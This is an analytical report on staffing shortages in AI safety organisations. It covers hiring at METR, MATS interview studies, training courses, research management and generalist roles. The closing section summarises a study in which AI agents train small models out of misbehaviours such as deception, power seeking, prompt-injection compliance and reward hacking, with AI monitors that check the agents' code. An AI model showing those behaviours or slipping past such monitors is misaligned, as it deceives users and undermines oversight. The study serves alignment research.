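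### Few candidates or a high bar?

METR might struggle to hire because few people can do the work, or because it rejects people who could. Its demanding selection process may include a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. METR has good reason to be careful, since an undetected fault in a task can distort a result that companies and forecasters rely on. But this process can turn away people who would have done the job well.

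Knowing how many candidates pass every stage, and how many of those accept an offer, would help show how METR could hire more people. If 20 candidates a year pass and 15 of them choose an AI company instead, higher pay would help METR more than easier tests. If only three pass and all of them accept, METR would have to relax its standards or wait for the field to train more people.

Without those numbers, the growth of other organisations offers one clue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of this came from hiring and some from existing researchers moving to safety work. The figure is OpenAI's own, and its researchers don't necessarily do the same work as METR's. Still, it suggests that many capable people already work in the industry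 and that a large company can redirect them much faster than METR can recruit them.

The UK's AI Security Institute is considerably larger than METR, so an evaluator outside the AI companies can grow well beyond 35 people, at least with government backing. The institute's size doesn't show how hard it has been to recruit staff, or whether its managers would also call a shortage of people their main constraint.

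METR's hiring may take people from other safety work, but a member of its staff said in an online discussion that only two or three of its employees had been working full time on technical AI safety when they joined. METR tracks this when hiring because it doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

A critic disagreed. They recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had spent four to eight years working on safety projects or looking for them, and thought most would be doing something related if METR did not exist. If so, hiring them eased METR's shortage by worsening another organisation's. The METR employee replied that METR had hired one of these people straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate. The employee also saw a big contrast with Anthropic, and named 30 people who had joined it with experience in the field.

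The two sides were partly counting different things. The critic included grantmakers and people who had done safety research as students, and considered generalists and good communicators more valuable than additional technical researchers. The METR employee counted only full-time technical jobs, and admitted that an earlier version of the claim had been too strong. If the narrower count is right, METR has hired most of its technical staff from people without full-time experience in AI safety, so it has more potential recruits than the small number of established safety researchers.

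Painter thinks that clear rules, from either government or industry, would lead more employees of AI companies to join METR despite the lack of equity, and that the field could then grow very quickly. Lawmakers in Washington are considering a bill that would require developers of large AI models to undergo third-party safety audits, and METR might become one of the auditors. Such rules would also give evaluators more work, so METR could hire many more people and still be short of staff.

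## What hiring managers said they lacked in 2024 and 2025

MATS Research, which runs fellowships, interviewed people across the field about their hiring in early 2024 and again in late 2025. In 2024, most technical employers wanted people who could run experiments quickly. By the end of 2025, they mainly complained of having too few senior staff to supervise the juniors who wanted to join.

### Who MATS asked

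For the first study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024), MATS held 31 interviews, lasting from 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, strategists, social scientists, funders and policy experts. It promised them anonymity and published a "distilled consensus" that doesn't reveal who held which view. For the second study, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, analysed their answers and wrote the report. He describes it as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

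Neither study reports how many people named each problem, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone complained about a lack of supervisors or only a few managers did so forcefully. Differences between the two studies also don't reliably show how needs changed, because MATS interviewed fewer people the second time and extended its questions to policy and governance jobs.

MATS also has a reason to emphasise shortages, because it supplies candidates to these employers and depends on donations. But the main finding of 2025, that employers have more junior candidates than they can supervise, is more credible because it is awkward for an organisation that trains junior researchers.

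### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 study divided people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and may start a new line of research. Amplifiers understand the technical work well enough to contribute to it but are most useful as managers and communicators. In a project to detect deception from a model's activations, a Connector might explain why deception should be detectable from the activations, an Iterator would test forty versions of the detector, and an Amplifier would keep the team on schedule.

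Different employers wanted different types:

| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | ML engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the big companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. They also required very strong software skills, because many programmers would struggle to navigate the companies' enormous codebases. Organisations with fewer than ten staff usually existed to pursue their founder's idea, so they had little use for another Connector. The founder could generally manage such a small team, and the organisation could rarely afford a separate manager. At about 20 employees, the founder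 could no longer manage the team alone, and the organisation began to look for Amplifiers.

Few employers wanted Connectors, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become one. One interviewee complained that there were already a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Low demand from existing organisations doesn't show that the field needs few Connectors. One reader of the study compared asking these organisations how many they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector with a good new idea may do more by founding an organisation, and the study included little about what new organisations would need. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments.

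A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed what the 2024 study said about AI companies, since the team regarded managers as its most important hires at the time. They also thought the study underrated research engineers, without whom *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible. One of the study's contributors replied that MATS had been considering how many people employers needed. One manager lets a team add five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need a manager most urgently and still need far more Iterators than managers.

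The contributor added that many interviewees had asked for roughly 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Management is the binding constraint for an employer like that, because nobody would have time to manage the Iterators if it hired them before the Amplifiers.

### Why employers turn away people they say they need

Teichman heard a similar complaint from technical organisations in 2025, this time about senior researchers. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, even if the organisation has money for more salaries.

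Suppose an organisation has six senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It can take on at most 18 juniors, even if a donor doubles its budget or 500 people apply instead of 50. If each senior supervised four, the organisation could take on 24, but each junior would get a quarter less attention and might take longer to become independent.

Once the eighteen places are full, the organisation can grow only by hiring people who need little supervision. It may reject a gifted graduate while a senior post stays empty for a year. Its director can therefore truthfully report a shortage of talent even though the organisation has rejected 482 applicants.

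An organisation that stops hiring juniors also stops training future supervisors. Suppose an organisation has six supervisors, each responsible for three juniors. If a third of the eighteen juniors stay and become supervisors after three years, it will have twelve supervisors, enough for 36 people. If it had hired no juniors, it would have six at most. But training juniors is risky for a small nonprofit, because the best ones may leave for an AI company that pays far more.

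BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports Teichman's account. Hiring managers told BlueDot that they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks of AI. They would accept a strong record from outside the field. The post is undated. It also recommends BlueDot's own course as the way into AI safety, so BlueDot has much the same stake in the answers as MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, also concludes that senior researchers are scarce. However, the review relies heavily on MATS, as it acknowledges, and cites BlueDot as confirmation, so it adds little independent evidence.

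None of these sources measures how many people a senior researcher can supervise. If the true number is six and managers believe it is three, organisations could double their junior staff without hiring another supervisor.

According to MATS Research, some large organisations clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules. Teichman doesn't name these organisations, and team leaders who want more staff may overestimate how many people their teams could absorb. If a safety team does have room to grow, though, more training for researchers wouldn't help, but an executive could solve the problem by giving the team more posts.

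### The view from the applicants

Applicants also describe obstacles unrelated to supervision. Andy Jones's 2021 call for engineers, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, drew replies from several people who wanted to help and couldn't. One experienced engineer was raising a child and could work only part-time and remotely. Another lived in Ukraine and asked whether Anthropic would ever hire people to work from abroad. A self-taught web developer had spent four years looking for a way into ML or AI safety, and felt that the field kept declaring an emergency while implying that only the top 1% of programmers, living in the right place, could help.

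Redwood Research had just received 500 applications for an ML training course. It increased the places from 20 to 30 and still turned away many applicants who seemed promising and competent.

Under another copy of the post, a reader asked how there could be a shortage when so many people at effective altruism meetups, where AI safety is a common interest, were software engineers. Jones thought that many of them didn't know about the jobs or lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems. He added that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers" and wanted people to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. He said this requirement certainly lost Anthropic some talent, but had so far seemed worth it for the company's culture.

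Part of Anthropic's shortage in 2021 therefore came from its own choices about location and standards. Those choices may have been right, but they meant outsiders could infer little from the number of unfilled jobs about how many capable engineers wanted the work.

Inexperienced recruiters may also make employers too cautious. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that many people who run hiring in the field do it as a sideline and aren't confident they can recognise a good candidate, so they favour people they already know.

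Employers told Teichman that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a recommendation from a colleague they trusted to judge. Relying on this evidence is sensible when every hiring mistake wastes scarce supervision. But an engineer with ten years at a technology company may be as independent as these employers want and still have nobody in AI safety to vouch for them.

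### The missing engineering skills

Employers in the 2025 study wanted candidates to have more training in ML, but several of the skills they found lacking were in ordinary software engineering, including the ability to work in a large production codebase. A company's codebase can run to millions of lines, mostly written by other people, whereas a student project may be a few hundred lines that the student wrote recently. A new engineer at a company has to find the right place for a change without breaking the programs that depend on that code.

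Employers also wanted people who could judge how long their code needed to last, as Anthropic's engineers had to when they chose a quick way to shuffle activations. They also lacked people who could learn unfamiliar infrastructure quickly and people who could coordinate work with other teams.

BlueDot describes a composite of the engineer several employers wanted, someone who can design databases and ML pipelines, turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds information security, which nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required.

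Research taste may be the hardest skill to teach. It is the ability to choose promising questions, keep a project to a manageable size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. People who have it need less supervision, so employers who say they can't find it and those who say they lack supervisors are partly describing the same shortage.

Such skills are also hard to test for. Jones and several other engineers tried to define what makes a software engineer great and got lost in the details, so he settled for his pull-request test.

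### Training more engineers

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London that teaches ML engineering for safety research. Participants work in pairs. They build a small language model, learn interpretability methods such as linear probes and sparse autoencoders, train agents with reinforcement learning, and write evaluations. In the last week they do a short project and get career advice.

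ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, and 26 people finished it. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of their own ability rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken almost ten weeks. These are self-assessments, not test results, but they suggest that the course teaches ML quickly.

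It is less clear how much ARENA helps people find jobs. Six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them because they had attended ARENA or worked in the office that hosts it. At the end of the previous course, which ran in January and February 2026, four of the 29 participants were being considered for jobs, and one credited the course.

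Across the two courses, 3 of 55 people were being considered for a job because of ARENA on the day they finished. That is too early to judge the results, since most of the others were still applying or planned to. ARENA (2025) reports that earlier participants became engineers at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't give numbers. Comparing where participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place are working a year later would help.

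The course is fairly cheap. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) announces a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million). If that pays for three courses of 27 people, the cost is about £10,000 per person, far less than an engineer's annual salary.

Whether ARENA relieves the shortage depends largely on who attends. An experienced software engineer may lack only ML, which Jones thought someone who already knew the mathematics could learn in a few months of full-time study. ARENA could turn that engineer into a colleague who needs little supervision. A doctoral student would learn the same methods but might still need a senior researcher's help to choose and run projects.

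On the winter course, seven participants had at least a year's professional experience in software engineering, and seven had doctorates or were working towards them. On the summer course, four had that much engineering experience, and twelve had doctorates or were working towards them. ARENA's published curriculum includes no work in a large production codebase, so its graduates would have to learn that elsewhere.

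### Practice, trials and references

The shared codebase that employers suggested for fellows could fill that gap if fellows proposed changes to it and responded to reviews, as engineers do at a company. Open-source projects already offer some of this. Someone who fixes a bug in an inference server such as SGLang has to understand code that others wrote, and an employer can read the fix and the reviewers' comments. But both options need experienced engineers to review the work, and the field is short of their time.

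Some organisations wanted four-week work trials. They expected to assess four or five times as many candidates, although the candidates would produce less research. Replacing a three-month placement with a four-week trial only about triples the number of people each place can take in a year, so the organisations would also have to host more people at once.

Interviewees also made the opposite complaint, that even a three-month trial was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Four weeks may be enough to see how well an engineer writes code and works with the team, but is unlikely to show how a researcher chooses a new direction after the first project fails, which is the kind of independence organisations say they lack. Trials of either length also exclude people who can't leave their current job for a month, including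 many of the experienced engineers these organisations want.

Structured evaluations by mentors would be easier to introduce. A mentor would rate each departing fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, and future employers could read the ratings. Hiring managers say they learn little from academic references, because professors describe all their students as brilliant, but they give a lot of weight to the judgement of safety researchers they know.

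Some evidence suggests that mentors learn things about fellows that the application process misses. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, examines applicants' scores on a programming test. In one round, a randomly chosen accepted applicant would have outscored a randomly chosen rejected one about 77% of the time. Among accepted applicants, however, the scores had almost no correlation with their mentors' later ratings.

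The test may still be useful, because MATS had already rejected many of the low scorers, and differences among high scorers may matter less. But in another part of the analysis, everything in the applications together explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive rounds, so most of what the mentors noticed was not visible in the application.

A mentor's evaluation would help an employer avoid giving one of its eighteen supervised places to the wrong person, but it wouldn't add places or help engineers who never attended a fellowship. If mentors want their fellows to find jobs, they may also start to rate everyone highly, like the professors. MATS could guard against this by asking employers a year later how the fellows had done and comparing the answers with each mentor's ratings.

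## The shortage of research managers, operations staff and program managers

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that the binding constraint on AI safety was a shortage of "generalists" rather than researchers. The field uses this word for people in non-research roles, such as program managers, operations staff, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. Kairos runs training programmes for newcomers to the field, and Constellation runs a shared office for researchers in Berkeley. The two organisations wrote that money and ideas were available, but too few people could turn them into working projects.

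Kairos and Constellation published this argument to announce the Generator Residency, their new training programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They also employ generalists. By the summer, Kairos had doubled in size in six months and was recruiting for ten posts. Its staff know what hiring is like, but they would benefit if more people applied. Kairos also runs SPAR, the largest research training programme in the field, so its claim that additional researchers now bring smaller returns is more credible.

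### Where the figures come from

| | Research | Non-research | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | about 300 | Research: projection from data up to late 2024. Non-research: count, mostly from public data |
| Qualified applicants per post | dozens | often 0 to 5 | Anecdotes and the organisations' own experience |
| People working in the field | a few thousand | a few hundred | Rough estimate with no stated source |

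The fellowship figures cover all of AI safety. Several of the 20 research programmes are in policy, and the seven non-research programmes train journalists, founders, policy staff, communicators and organisers of university groups. None of the seven is specifically for research managers or operations staff, so the figure of 300 overstates how many people are training for those jobs.

The figures also don't show that training is more lopsided than employment. There are seven or eight research fellows for every non-research fellow, and perhaps ten researchers for every person in another role, so fellowship places are divided in roughly the same way as existing jobs. The field may need a higher proportion of generalists than it has, but Kairos and Constellation have to prove that. Their estimate of a few thousand researchers is also uncertain. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter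 2023-24 Retrospective*, put the number of technical researchers at about 500. The field has grown since then, and the newer estimate may include people who study policy.

The comparison of applicants is more persuasive because it concerns actual vacancies, but Kairos and Constellation don't name the employers because they hadn't asked permission to discuss recent hiring rounds. They counted applicants as qualified only if they were competent, committed to reducing AI risk and knowledgeable about the field. They also considered only non-research posts that require more knowledge than an introductory course provides. Their figures suggest that very few of the hundreds of people who apply for such a post have all three qualities, but don't show that the work requires them all.

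Kairos and Constellation call generalists the binding constraint because the field has more projects than people to run them and because generalists are harder to recruit than researchers. The second reason alone would show only that the posts are hard to fill. The projects they cite are mostly efforts to recruit newcomers, expand policy work and communicate with the public. They don't identify any alignment experiments delayed by the lack of a manager.

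### Hard and soft operations

Kairos and Constellation divide operations into two kinds to answer the likely objection that, if hundreds of people apply for an operations job, some of them must be able to do it. "Hard" operations, such as finance, law and personnel, depend on professional expertise, and an organisation can usually hire for them from outside the field. "Soft" operations, such as managing programmes and finding and developing talented people, depend more on understanding AI safety and caring about it.

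An accountant can do an alignment nonprofit's books much as they would any other nonprofit's. But someone organising a workshop on AI control has to know which researchers work on it, which of their disagreements deserve a day's discussion, and whether an unfamiliar applicant has a good idea. A manager without that knowledge could run the event smoothly but invite the wrong people.

Jobs often combine the two kinds. Joping Chai, the People & Operations Manager at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, came from outside the AI safety community. According to the event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, she had worked for the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. The job in MATS's *Program Coordinator, Main Program* is nearer the soft end. The coordinator works with research managers and a selection committee to make sure that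 every fellow who wants to continue is evaluated on time. Much of this is ordinary project management, though the people and decisions are particular to AI safety.

The distinction also leaves out the technical program managers that Anthropic wants, who have a background in ML research or engineering. Training more generalists would do little to fill that job, because someone who has organised conferences and knows everybody in the field may still be unable to decide how to share computing power between two research teams.

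### Can an experienced outsider learn the field in weeks?

Two professionals who were trying to enter AI safety studied the shortage independently, and learned of the claim by Kairos and Constellation only when they had almost finished. They contacted about 20 organisations and based their initial findings on seven interviews, including a follow-up with one interviewee, and one written answer. Most of the respondents worked on governance or on bringing people into the field, so the findings provide little evidence about technical teams. The interviewers also expected to find a shortage when they began.

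The interviewers found that organisations felt the shortage unevenly. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the roles they handled in a year were close to operations. But the leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring for such roles was not among its main problems, because a referral had met its most recent need. The interviewers suggested that referrals may hide the shortage. An organisation whose director already knows a good operations manager has no trouble until that person leaves.

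The interviews also suggested that the shortage was of senior people. Many motivated juniors wanted to enter the field, but few candidates had years of experience running organisations or dealing with governments and businesses. Several respondents thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to fill most generalist roles. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. The new employee learned the essentials within weeks and made the organisation considerably more efficient.

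The respondents disagreed about what background research managers need. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research. Another thought that seniority mattered more and that the rest could be learned in weeks. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that anyone could learn the field so quickly without a lot of individual teaching. He also worried about promoting outsiders who never came to understand the field's disagreements about strategy. Such a person might do well as an accountant but badly as a director, and another organisation might later hire them for a job that didn't suit them.

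The size of the shortage depends partly on how long newcomers take to learn about AI safety. Suppose 300 people apply for a program manager's job. Twenty have managed similar programs elsewhere, and three of those twenty also know AI safety well. An employer that requires both has three candidates, while one willing to spend six weeks teaching a newcomer has twenty. If the first employer rejects all three and leaves the job open for six months, it loses far more time than the teaching would have taken.

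A hiring manager in a second round of interviews routinely found at least 20 applicants per vacancy who looked ready for the next stage, far more than the 0 to 5 reported by Kairos and Constellation. But applicants who look good on paper may not be able to do the job. At another organisation, people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did well because they set priorities and used their own judgement. An employer who relaxed the requirement to know the field would still need to test for those abilities.

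### What happens to people who try to move in

The second round had 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were trying to join the field and seven with people on the hiring side. Most of the professionals got in touch because of the first article, so people who had joined the field easily may be missing from the sample.

One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, for a job managing a small team. Some organisations preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person. Five people on the hiring side described screening for values with questions that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Seven of the professionals eventually felt they could not keep trying.

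Employers also have trouble screening applicants. One received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. Generative AI has made it easy to produce a polished application, and one recruiter met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. This gives employers even more reason to rely on referrals.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer's attempt to enter AI safety. Marais spent six months treating her paid work as a side project. During that time she volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and a whole website for the other. She also took a course, attended a conference and followed the advice of career advisers, who assured her that the field needed her skills. By June she had promising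 leads but no paid contract.

A commenter who worked in communications replied that people should stop saying the field is "bottlenecked on generalists" and say instead that it lacks highly skilled generalists. He argued that if demand for generalists were that high, candidates would not have to work unpaid for months. Ben West, who was trying to hire some, asked how he could put that in an advertisement. He said that calling the job "senior" might discourage talented young people, and that asking for "highly skilled" applicants would mostly test their self-confidence. He could ask trusted contacts for names, but then he would never hire anyone outside his circle.

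Marais was offering web design, so her experience doesn't contradict the claim that program managers and chiefs of staff are scarce. It does show that "generalist" is too broad a term to guide a career, because a field can have more than enough web designers and still have too few people to run a fellowship.

### Why research managers are hard to find

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026, calls research management a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some familiarity with AI safety research, good interpersonal skills and management experience. People who know the research usually want to do it themselves rather than manage it, and experienced managers in other industries may never have considered the field.

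80,000 Hours based the article on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, and says other leaders have told it similar things. MATS employs many research managers, so Kidd knows the job well but has an interest in attracting applicants. According to the article, research managers don't have to be great researchers, and project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all be good at the job. 80,000 Hours also reports a shortage of executives and encourages people who have managed and expanded a team of at least 30 to apply, even if they have little direct experience of AI.

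Some research managers do have backgrounds like these. *About my Job* is by someone who spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services before joining MATS. MATS's staff profile *Bryce Woodworth* describes a regional lead who had been a software engineer and productivity coach and had started AI safety groups in California. *What I like about MATS and research management* is by a research manager who was drawn to the work partly because he doesn't enjoy doing research and likes learning about many areas instead of specialising in one. He prefers to call himself a "research coach". People like him could help relieve the shortage, but they may not look at jobs with "research" in the title.

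### A research manager's week

At MATS, each participant has a research manager and a mentor, who is an established researcher. By default, the mentor meets the participant for 30 minutes a week to discuss results and decide what to try next. The research manager deals with almost everything else, from missed goals and conflicts with collaborators to career plans and poor sleep. The manager may also help the participant choose which questions to ask the mentor, so that things the mentor doesn't need to know don't take up the half-hour.

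In *About my Job*, the former product manager describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes, plus roughly an hour per participant for follow-up work such as helping with a grant application. He found he could often help without understanding the technical details, by asking what was most uncertain or why one experiment should come before another. He had to push himself to be critical, because too much encouragement early in a project can leave someone running experiments they won't learn anything from.

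*Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a job advertisement from the AI governance training organisation GovAI, gives the most recent figure for how many people one manager supports. Each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows and meets each of them weekly. If each fellow took the 90 minutes described in *About my Job*, this would take 15 to 22.5 hours a week, leaving the rest for other duties, including selecting fellows from nearly 20,000 applications a year for about 100 places. GovAI offered a salary of £83,000 to £105,000, and preferred but didn't require research experience.

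A research manager can therefore support several times as many people as the senior researcher in the earlier example, who had capacity for about three juniors. But the manager doesn't replace the senior researcher, because at both MATS and GovAI someone else is responsible for judging the research itself.

### Does research management help?

Rocket and colleagues asked participants and mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme what they had gained from research management. The median participant reported getting 10% more done and gaining 10 productive hours, and valued the benefit at $1,000. The median mentor also reported getting 10% more done, but reported gaining four hours and valued the benefit at $3,000.

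The answers don't quite agree, because 10 extra hours is only 2.5% of the about 400 hours in ten weeks of full-time work. Participants may have got more done mainly because they chose better experiments, or their answers may have been guesses. Nobody compared participants with similar people who had no research manager.

If the medians are treated as averages, the 63 participants and 20 mentors benefited by about $123,000 in total. The programme would have needed about five research managers, each supporting 10 to 15 participants. Three months of their wages at GovAI's current rates would come to between £104,000 and £131,000, somewhat more than the reported benefit. This comparison is crude, since a few people may have benefited far more than the median, but it doesn't suggest that research managers produce value many times greater than their cost.

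The four hours that a research manager saves a mentor matter most for the shortage of supervisors that employers described in 2025. Meeting one participant for half an hour a week takes five hours over ten weeks, so the saved time is almost enough for a mentor to meet with one more person. But the mentor would also have to read drafts and think about the project, and 95% of the mentors said that supervising another participant would take time from their own work.

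Research managers may be more useful when mentors are less available. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers the four months after the main programme, when 36 participants continued their projects more independently and MATS had two full-time research managers in London. Participants found research management more helpful than before, largely because their mentors were less involved. Some needed very little of it, and some junior participants with limited experience of working with managers weren't sure how best to use one. About 75% of participants published their results in some form, but there was no comparison group to show how much the managers contributed.

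The evidence that management affects research is stronger in other fields. *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2020) studied 42 public research laboratories in India. The laboratories received new managers at different times between 1994 and 2006, which made it possible to separate the effect of a new manager from changes that affected every laboratory. Managers who supported the national research reforms raised patenting by 58% and citations per scientist by 22%. These managers ran whole laboratories, so the study is more relevant to the shortage of executives than to someone who meets a fellow for half an hour a week.

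### The Generator Residency

The Generator Residency ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Kairos and Constellation planned for 15 to 30 residents and paid each $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first few weeks proposing projects and getting to know people at Constellation, then carried out a project with a budget and an experienced mentor. The organisers planned to let some continue for another three months. The stipend alone comes to about $15,000 per person for eleven weeks, which is more than ARENA's five-week engineering course costs.

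The programme was meant to give juniors something to show employers. A would-be researcher can take a course, join a fellowship and publish a paper, but Kairos and Constellation saw no similar route for generalists. Organisations wouldn't give important operations work to untested people, who then had nowhere to prove themselves.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the work of the 27 participants in a residency. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their challenges and began testing a series of workshops on managing people. He writes that new managers in the field typically get no training and often learn by trial and error. Bryan Sukidi built a directory where organisations can share information about promising applicants, with the applicants' consent. Employers could use it to find good candidates whom another organisation had turned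 down. Andrew Wei worked on recruitment and strategy at METR, which says it can't find enough staff. Two other residents organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field.

Most of the projects aimed to recruit people, match them with jobs or support university groups. If they succeed, they may bring in more researchers and managers later, but few gave residents practice in running a research team. Hajj's workshops come closest to addressing the shortage that 80,000 Hours described, and could help researchers who have become managers without training.

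Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted jobs would have full-time ones within a year of finishing. The description of the cohort, published in August, gives no placement results, and that year doesn't end until August 2027. The organisers estimate that organisations hire five to ten field-building generalists a year from existing programmes, so the programme would more than double that number if 14 of its 27 residents found work. As with ARENA, comparing the residents with applicants who just missed a place would help show how many would have found jobs anyway.

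The residency also comes late. Its organisers write in *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* that the field loses most potential generalists earlier, after they have learned about AI safety but before they have done anything that would get them into a fellowship. SPAR has therefore added projects for generalists, with mentors from several organisations. Gen Stream's founders, themselves early-career generalists, are trying to start a programme in London, partly because Generator runs only once a year and only in the United States. They warn that a cohort may not go ahead.

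These programmes mainly help people at the start of their careers. An experienced manager with a family may not be able to spend a summer in Berkeley, and already has the professional skills the residency is meant to develop. A short paid contract might suit that person better, because they could learn about the field while the employer saw how they work. One person who replied to Marais suggested this for communications, legal and personnel work. Recruitment and event planning would also divide easily into short contracts, but a research manager would need to stay until a research project was finished.

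## AI agents as engineers in alignment research

An organisation that can't find enough engineers, or enough senior people to supervise them, could give some of the work to AI agents, which write code, run it and try to fix errors. How much this would speed up its research depends on how much of that research is engineering.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program limits the gain. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

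S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A ten-week alignment project might consist of six weeks of engineering and four weeks of choosing experiments, interpreting results and writing. If agents made the engineering ten times faster, it would take three working days and the whole project would take 4.6 weeks, making it about 2.2 times as fast as before. The work that the agents didn't speed up would then take 87% of the time. Even agents that did the engineering instantly would raise the speedup only to 2.5. Keeping the tenfold engineering speedup and halving the other four weeks would raise it to 3.8. If the researcher needed an extra week to check what the agents did, the speedup would fall from 2.2 to 1.8.

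The hypothetical team described earlier has ideas for eight experiments a month, engineers to build three and computing power to run ten. If agents made its engineers ten times as productive, they could build 30, but the team would run only eight because it would have no more ideas. If the agents also had good ideas, the team could run ten, the most its computing power allows. In both cases the shortage of engineers would be over, but the tenfold gain in their productivity would only about triple the number of experiments the team runs.

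### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley reported an experiment in which agents supplied the ideas as well as the code. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. The ten were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

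For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before it has seen any results, so that it can't change its reasoning to fit them.
3. A monitor, also built from Claude, reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
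4. The agent's program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts its code and result where the other four can build on them.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, while one that closes half on all three scores 0.5, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest test. The evaluation also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

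The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods beat the untrained model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool for provoking misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. But when Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents' success therefore depended on having several benchmarks, which people had chosen and validated for them.

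### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outscored the best human method on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human method.

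Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see a result and revise their ideas. This matters a great deal under the scoring rule, since a person whose method fixed three benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged got zero, while an agent in the same position could see which benchmark had failed and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate true performance.

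The cost comparison is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours each would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the GPUs and, more importantly, the labour of the people who built the benchmarks and the system around the agents. But an organisation that already has those can afford to have agents test a hundred mediocre ideas to find a good one.

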